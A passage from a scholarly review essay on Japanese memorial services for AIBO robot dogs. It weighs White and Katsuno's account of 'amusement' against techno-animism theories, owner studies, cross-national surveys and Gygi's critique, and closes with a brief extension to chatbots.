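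White has since extended the idea beyond robots. In *Affect As Cultural Critique*, White, Cook and De Antoni (2026) again ask whether the best response to a puzzle in the field might be to cultivate a feeling rather than formulate an answer.

This approach risks circularity, because researchers who have decided to enjoy contradictions will probably report that contradictions are enjoyable. White and Katsuno have a partial defence, because Ōi, Ukai and Gotō were laughing while the researchers were still frowning. But all three are Buddhist priests, whose tradition has long used paradox to teach, so their laughter may owe more to their training than to robots. White and Katsuno say Ōi would readily admit that experimenting with robots mattered more than Buddhist playfulness, but they don't quote him saying it.

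A shared mood can also hide disagreement. In *Love X Robot*, a conference paper on fieldwork at the robot maker Groove X, White describes moments when the anthropologist and an engineer did not feel the same way, to balance research that focuses on attunement. The 2021 article would have been stronger with a few such moments.

### Whose amusement was it?

White attended only one service. In a conference abstract, White and Katsuno call Ōi and Norimatsu the "two primary organizers" of the ceremonies, and in the article they rely on them more than on anyone else. They quote no owner who had given up an AIBO. For owners' feelings, they draw on other scholars, including Kubo, Gygi, and Elena Knox and Katsumi Watanabe, who published a conference paper on the AIBO rites in 2018.

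More time at the temple might not have helped much. National Geographic describes the ceremonies as closed events where A-FUN's employees stand in for the robots' families.

Suzuki quotes two of the letters that owners sent with their robots, and neither sounds playful. One owner was relieved that there would be a prayer. Another wrote, "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye," and asked A-FUN to use the robot to help other AIBO.

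White and Katsuno could fairly reply that amusement, as they define it, allows for grief. The second owner wept over a pet and in the same letter offered it for parts, which is very close to treating it as alive and artificial at once. But if laughter, reverence and tears can all be signs of amusement, it is hard to say what an owner would have to feel for White and Katsuno to be wrong.

White and Katsuno acknowledge some of these limits. They call the services an "admittedly marginal" scene and say they are wary of the alluring figure of an enlightened monk on a hill. They don't recommend amusement over other feelings, and they accept that caring for artificial life isn't always good for people. Yet they conclude that amusement helps to "sustain the conditions for human-robot intimacy in Japan". One service and a year of conversations, mostly with priests and enthusiasts, can't support a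 claim about the whole country.

### What owners say at home

Miyazawa and Yoshie offer a partial check from people who live with the newer aibo. Besides interviewing their five owners, they looked at the owners' videos and social media posts and observed an aibo café event in December 2022. They sorted what they found into three themes:

- **Emotional reciprocity.** Owners felt that aibo responded to them, for example by greeting them at the door or looking sad after a scolding. When it went away for repair, they felt a temporary loss and compared its absence to a stay in hospital.
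- **Growth.** Owners spoke of "raising" their aibo and enjoyed watching it learn. Some had named theirs after a pet that had died.
- **Community.** Owners met at cafés and rallies, where they exchanged business cards made for their aibo.

These findings support the claim that users develop a sense of life by looking after a robot. The business cards are also a good example of amusement, since it is hard to be entirely serious when handing one over for a robot dog. The community theme adds what owners learn from one another, which White and Katsuno say little about. For example, a newcomer at an aibo café can learn from the regulars how to talk about a robot's moods.

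But Miyazawa and Yoshie do not report asking whether owners thought aibo was alive, or how they reconciled this with its being a machine, so the study can't show that amusement sustains the bond. They call for more varied participants, studies that follow owners over time, and data logged by the robots.

Gray's (2026) Stanford master's thesis, *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, offers a closer match. Gray interviewed an older man in Tokyo who lives with his wife and a LOVOT named SAKURA. At first he worried that he might not be able to keep loving a robot, but he got used to it day by day, and after four years he couldn't imagine life without SAKURA. When Gray asked whether it had a heart or soul, he said, "I feel it," then added that a computer had created this heart. He seemed untroubled by holding both ideas, though he sounds more devoted than amused.

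His account suggests that people slowly learn to sense life in a robot. But Aya, the LOVOT fan in White's fieldwork, felt moved at once, and Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, attributes the AIBO funerals partly to universal psychological tendencies. These accounts are compatible if most people can be moved by a lifelike robot straight away, but whether the feeling lasts depends on care and practice. The "three-month barrier" that worries robot companies suggests the feeling often fades.

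Gray's interview is not an independent test. The man Gray interviewed is an ambassador for Robot Friendly, a project that gives stickers to shops and cafés where robots are welcome, so he has a cause to promote. Gray also thanks White and adopts affect as method. The field is small. White and Katsuno thank Kubo, Gygi and Knox in their article, and Knox wrote a chapter for *Affect as Cultural Critique*. These ties are not improper, but agreement among people who read and advise one another is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

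Gray admits that the thesis leaves out people who rejected or abandoned their robots. Miyazawa and Yoshie did not interview any either, and an owner who has lost interest in an AIBO is unlikely to send it to a temple with a letter.

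## Do the services show that Japanese people believe objects have souls?

A simpler explanation of the AIBO services, much better known than White and Katsuno's, is that Japanese people have always believed that objects have souls, so a funeral for a robot is an old custom with a new object. Many Japanese people offer this explanation themselves. When asked about owners' efforts to save their robots, one person interviewed for National Museums Liverpool's *aibo the robo-dog* credited Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, and said that "we can even personify a table". Ōi gave White and Katsuno a Buddhist version, saying his teachers had taught him that everything has consciousness.

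Scholars call the idea techno-animism, after animism, the belief that things such as trees, rivers or tools have a soul or spirit. Kureha (呉羽, 2021) criticizes the idea in *日本人とロボット* and traces it to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Umesao Tadao to industrial designers in Kyoto. Umesao said that as development destroyed the countryside, the gods had begun to live in buildings and machines. He cited the New Year decorations people hung on their cars and the rice cakes they put in front of their telephones and televisions. Another anthropologist, Okuno Takuji, was using the term by 1983.

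The idea has three well-known versions in English. Anne Allison, in her 2006 book *Millennial Monsters*, wrote of an "animist unconscious" behind Japanese toys and cartoon characters. She thought that both folk religion and companies fed it, the companies by selling enchantment to people who felt lonely and stressed. Jennifer Robertson gave Shinto a larger role. In her account, vital forces called *kami* are present in trees and rivers as well as in dolls, cars and robots, and *inochi*, the Japanese word for life, can apply to a made object. On this view, robots count as living things within Shinto.

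Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok wrote of a "Shinto cosmogram" to avoid claims about what people privately believe. They took the term "cosmogram" from the historian John Tresch. It means a physical object that gives a society a shared model of the whole world. They hoped Japan's cosmogram would help scholars rethink the Western division between active people and passive things.

### Gygi's objections

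Gygi writes in *Robot Companions* that historians know very little about early Shinto, and that one of them, Kuroda Toshio, called the idea of an original Shinto free of Buddhist influence a "ghost image". Gygi traces the modern picture of a gentle religion of nature to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who wanted to connect national identity with an ancient faith. Kureha adds that Japanese people did not live in particular harmony with nature. They cut down forests on a huge scale and saved what was left through practical rules on felling and replanting.

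Gygi also finds that many of the standard examples aren't Shinto. Memorial services for laboratory monkeys follow a Buddhist pattern. Jensen and Blok used a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as an example of Shinto, but it followed a Buddhist pattern too, and a magazine had already called it the "Buddhist Monk Machine." The people behind the robot explained it to a journalist in more practical terms, saying that it never missed an anniversary and the service was free.

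Another example undermines the theory that Shinto makes robots sacred. Robert Geraci, who defends the theory, reports that Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for their robots in the early 1980s but dropped them as the robots became more numerous. If people saw a spirit in every machine, it is odd that they stopped honouring it once the machines were no longer a novelty, although the managers might have kept the belief and ended the ceremonies only to save time. Gygi concludes that techno-animism is a belief scholars hold about what Japanese people believe.

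The AIBO services fit the Shinto version of this claim badly, since Ōi, a Nichiren Buddhist priest, conducts them and a repair company supplies the robots. A Buddhist version fits better, but even Ōi had not understood his own tradition's teaching on Buddha-nature before AIBO. If a trained priest needed a robot dog to feel what his religion taught, ordinary owners are unlikely to have absorbed the idea simply by growing up in Japan.

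The service also struck people in Japan as strange. ISPR's *Japanese owners hold funerals for 'dead' robot dogs* (2015), a reposted news report, quotes a man who was "thrilled over the interesting mismatch" between the new technology and the conventional rite. A-FUN's Funabashi said in the same report that he didn't know whether people would grow fond of the next generation of robots, which suggests he didn't think that Japanese people see a soul in every machine.

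### Two ways for a thing to seem alive

Gygi thinks people can make objects seem alive through particular practices, which he calls a technology of animation. He builds on the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David, who argued that people come to treat something as a person by socialising with it, rather than by first deciding that it is a person.

Gygi sorts these practices along two scales. One runs from absorbed use to opacity. In use, a skilled calligrapher's brush becomes almost part of the body and seems to move with a life of its own, until the calligrapher puts it down. Things at the opaque end, such as the "secret Buddhas", statues that temples rarely or never display, seem to have an inner life because nobody can access it.

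The other scale runs from docility to resistance, which Gygi calls recalcitrance. Resistance can make a machine seem to have a will, in Japan or anywhere else. A driver thinks of a car that starts every morning as just a car, but swears at it as if it had acted on purpose when it fails to start on the day of a job interview.

Gygi supports his view with a story from 1082 about a priest named Eikan, who was walking in worship around a statue of the Buddha Amida. The statue stepped down from the altar to join him, and Eikan stopped in astonishment. Amida looked back and told Eikan that he was slow. Gygi takes Eikan's surprise to suggest that even a devout priest did not expect a consecrated statue to behave like a living thing.

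The two scales describe cases better than they predict them. An object can seem alive because it obeys perfectly or because it refuses to obey, so almost any example will fit somewhere. But Gygi offers the scales only as an aid to thinking, and they help explain what happened among AIBO's owners.

### The dog that tore the screen

Kubo did fieldwork with owners who met to exchange AIBO clothes and software they had written themselves. In one incident from this fieldwork that Gygi retells, an AIBO at a community centre walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and then pushed its head through the paper. Its owner ran over to free it while the others looked worried and laughed. AIBO's developers would have blamed a sensor for failing to recognise the screen as an obstacle, but the owner said this AIBO was mischievous and reckless.

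In the other incident, AIBO seemed to dislike some people because it ignored them when they told it to shake hands. Its voice recognition did not respond well to voices of a certain pitch.

Sony designed AIBO to disobey now and then, but these faults were unintended. People saw them as personality because of how the faults looked and how people responded to them. AIBO paused and looked around before it tore the screen, as if making up its mind. The owner then rushed to help, as people do with a pet in trouble, and Kubo argues that the same act would otherwise have looked like a malfunction. The voice problem looked like a preference because it affected the same people every time. If AIBO had ignored people at random, its owner would probably have sent it for repair.

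The other owners' laughter mattered too. Tech Briefs' *People not design features make a robot social* reports on research at weekly meetings of aibo owners in a Tokyo café. Malte Jung, one of the researchers, argues that understanding what makes a robot social requires looking at the community around it.

Kubo attributes the meaning of AIBO's behaviour to the robot's movement among people and things. He rejects the idea that the meaning came from "Japanese culture", in the sense of a habit of seeing everything as animate. Culture is still part of his account, because the engineers drew on familiar stories about robots and owners interpreted AIBO through the meanings of things in their homes. A person who has lived with a puppy can recognise mischief in a robot without believing that objects have souls.

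The owners Kubo studied did not attribute life itself, *inochi*, to AIBO, but found it an "enigmatic existence". Gygi connects this to opacity, arguing that AIBO seemed lively because owners could not see why it did what it did. Owners also had plenty of reminders that it was a machine, since some wrote programs for it and all had to stop it from getting stuck or falling down the stairs.

This finding is a problem for Robertson's account because the people closest to the robot declined to use the word she relied on. It doesn't settle the question of souls, however, because Japanese has a separate word for soul, *tamashii*. Ukai and Matsunaga, whom White and Katsuno interviewed, were willing to see tamashii in objects, so an owner could deny that AIBO was alive and still want a priest to pray for its soul.

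Some people like robots because they seem to lack the inner life that, according to techno-animism, Japanese people see in them. After a dance performance in London with small humanoid robots, a Japanese friend told Gygi that the robots were cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and so no selfishness. The friend felt "healed" by watching them fall over and get up again.

### A "sensibility particular to Japanese"

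White and Katsuno accept Gygi's criticism of "Japanese animism" but ask how the market for companion robots and the AI in those robots change people's capacity to sense life. They think this capacity can grow or shrink within a few years and that an ancient belief cannot explain such changes.

Ōi's prayer is awkward for them because, near the end, he says he is convinced that a "sensibility particular to Japanese" can save civilisation from the brink of a cliff. Kureha divides the techno-animist position into three claims: Japanese people have a special attitude to objects, the attitude comes from their traditions, and it suits the future better than Western attitudes do. Ōi's sentence makes the first and third claims. It also fits poorly with the rest of his prayer, which treats shallow observation as a failing of humans in general.

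White and Katsuno say of this sentence only that many people, Ōi included, get some satisfaction from calling the affinity uniquely Japanese. The prayer need not undermine their argument, because people are often wrong about where their feelings come from, and Ōi's own story is about learning from a robot. But if that satisfaction is part of what he enjoys at a service, then national pride is part of the amusement that White and Katsuno describe. They set it aside when they could have asked how much of the pleasure it accounts for.

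White and Katsuno come closer to this question in a later essay, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022), which examines *kansei* engineering, the attempt to turn customers' feelings about a product into its design. Some researchers in the field told them that it reflected a Japanese concern with the heart, in contrast to Western rationality. Yet the term *kansei* began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*. AIBO's emotional model was also foreign, since it drew on the work of Ekman, an American. White and Katsuno want scholars to keep the idea of culture but use it for differences within countries as well as between them, though their own essay still has to compare Japan with North America and Europe to make the point.

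### What people do in other countries

People without Shinto or Buddhism don't seem to find it harder to treat a robot as alive, though the popular explanation implies they should. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* describes an experiment by Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert with Pleo, a baby robot dinosaur that cries when someone holds it upside down. Groups each played with a Pleo for an hour, and then Darling and Gassert asked them to attack it with an axe. Everyone refused, even when they could save their own Pleo by destroying another group's. One person hit a robot only after Darling threatened to have them all smashed, and the room went quiet.

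Psychologists usually explain such reactions through evolution. Our ancestors benefited from recognising other agents quickly, whether friends or predators, so people still respond to anything that moves by itself as if it had aims. This explains why the tendency exists, but a cultural account is still needed to explain why a particular group shows it more often or gives it the form of a Buddhist service. *A comparison* argues that the two kinds of explanation complement each other for this reason.

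The best evidence about AIBO itself comes from Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, who analysed 6,438 posts in online AIBO forums. The posts came from 182 adult owners, according to Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*. The forums were in English, so most of the owners probably hadn't grown up with Shinto. Friedman and colleagues recorded how they wrote about the robot:

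| What owners' posts expressed | Share |
|---|---|
| AIBO as a piece of technology | 75% |
| Mental states, such as feelings | 60% |
| Social rapport with AIBO | 59% |
| AIBO as lifelike | 49% |

The first and last figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of these owners wrote about AIBO both as technology and as lifelike. White and Katsuno describe the same combination in Japan. Forum members may have been joking or using figures of speech, and so may owners at a Tokyo café.

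*Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad* also compares products, using 750 forum posts. People wrote about AIBO as if it were human or alive significantly more than they did about a robot vacuum cleaner or a tablet. The kind of machine evidently has a large effect on how people write about it, as Sony's engineers had hoped.

Owners on the older forums seldom wrote that AIBO had moral standing, for example that it deserved respect. A-FUN's staff wanted the services partly because they felt that the donated robots did deserve respect. This may reflect a real difference between countries, but nobody has asked both groups the same question, and the staff of a repair company are not typical owners.

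Surveys that compare countries have produced mixed results. Kureha's review of them is useful because it separates seeing a soul in an object from feeling friendly towards it, which techno-animists tend to conflate. A man who hits his television for misbehaving treats it as alive but isn't friendly towards it. Japanese folklore also has old tools that acquire souls and then take revenge on people.

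Japanese beliefs about souls do seem to differ from those in some other countries. In one survey, Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish students to say that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In another, Japanese students were more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object.

Japanese people and Westerners seem to differ little in how friendly they feel toward robots. A comparison of seven countries found Americans the most positive about robots. Another study found Japanese and European students equally positive. A third found Japanese university teachers more positive than American ones on a questionnaire, but no different on a test of automatic associations. Some evidence suggests that Japanese people like humanoid robots more than Europeans do, though this is of little help in understanding attitudes toward a robot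 dog.

These surveys treat nationality as if it were culture, a weakness that *A comparison* points out in an earlier survey of the same kind. That survey's Chinese participants were living in the Netherlands, and most of its participants were students. The criticism also applies to the surveys that found more belief in souls in Japan.

A better test would follow owners of the same robot in several countries and ask them separately whether objects can have souls, how attached they are to the robot and what they would do if it broke. The most informative comparison would be between owners in Japan who believe objects can have souls and those who don't. If belief drives the attachment, the believers should be more attached. If both groups are equally attached, the attachment comes from the robot and the years spent with it. The researchers could also offer owners elsewhere a farewell ceremony.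 Many might accept, which would suggest that Japan's services depend less on what people believe than on having priests who already perform kuyō for needles and dolls.

So far, the services show that Japan has a respectable way to part with a treasured object. More people in Japan than in some other countries say that objects can have souls, which may make the services feel more natural. But nobody has shown that this belief is why owners loved AIBO or sent it to the temple.

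### Robots and migrants

Gygi thinks the popular explanation survives partly because it is useful to companies and the government, which promote Japan as the natural home of robots. A story about ancient animism makes the robots look authentically Japanese. He notes that foreign writers compared the Japanese to industrial robots in the 1980s but portrayed them as friendly animists thirty years later.

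Gygi connects this image to immigration. Japan needs more people to care for the elderly, and many of the nurses who care for them come from the Philippines. In 2012 Prime Minister Abe pledged ¥2.39 billion, about $21 million, for nursing-care robots. Gygi fears that a country proud of welcoming robots will find it easier to keep foreigners out. Robertson, whose account of Shinto he rejects, shares this concern. Kureha cites Robertson's example of Paro, a robot seal that the city of Nanto entered in a family register in 2011, which listed its Japanese developer as its father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't have such a register unless they become citizens.

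Robot companies have since adopted the language of inclusion. According to White in Anthropology News, Hayashi Kaname, the head of Groove X, said in 2020 that "diversity" had so far referred to skin colour and gender but might one day erase the border between living and non-living things. White asks whether this vision undermines human diversity. He also cites James Wright's study of Pepper in a Japanese care home, where staff still had to operate the robot. Wright found that such robots displaced the skills and human contact involved in care without replacing the workers.

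All this evidence is about governments and companies, and none of it shows that people who love a robot become less welcoming to migrants. The popular explanation is dangerous when officials use it to present a labour policy as a national trait. AIBO is a poor example of this danger because it does no work that a migrant could have done.

### From robot dogs to chatbots

Tamura (2025), in *From Interiority to Interaction*, extends Gygi's approach to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tamura warns against an "interiority trap", the assumption that anything taking part in conversation, care or ritual must have a mind. On this view, a chatbot can act as a person in someone's life if they treat it as one, whether or not it has a mind. Users may credit it with a will of its own when it surprises them, and a skilled user may come to experience it as an extension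 of the self, like the calligrapher's brush.

The comparison works better for the brush than for the torn screen. AIBO's fault came across as mischief because a roomful of people laughed and its owner ran to help. A person alone with a chatbot that invents a fact is more likely to see a mistake. Tamura accepts that a malfunction can break the impression that the program is a person, and adds that the user and the program may then work to restore it.
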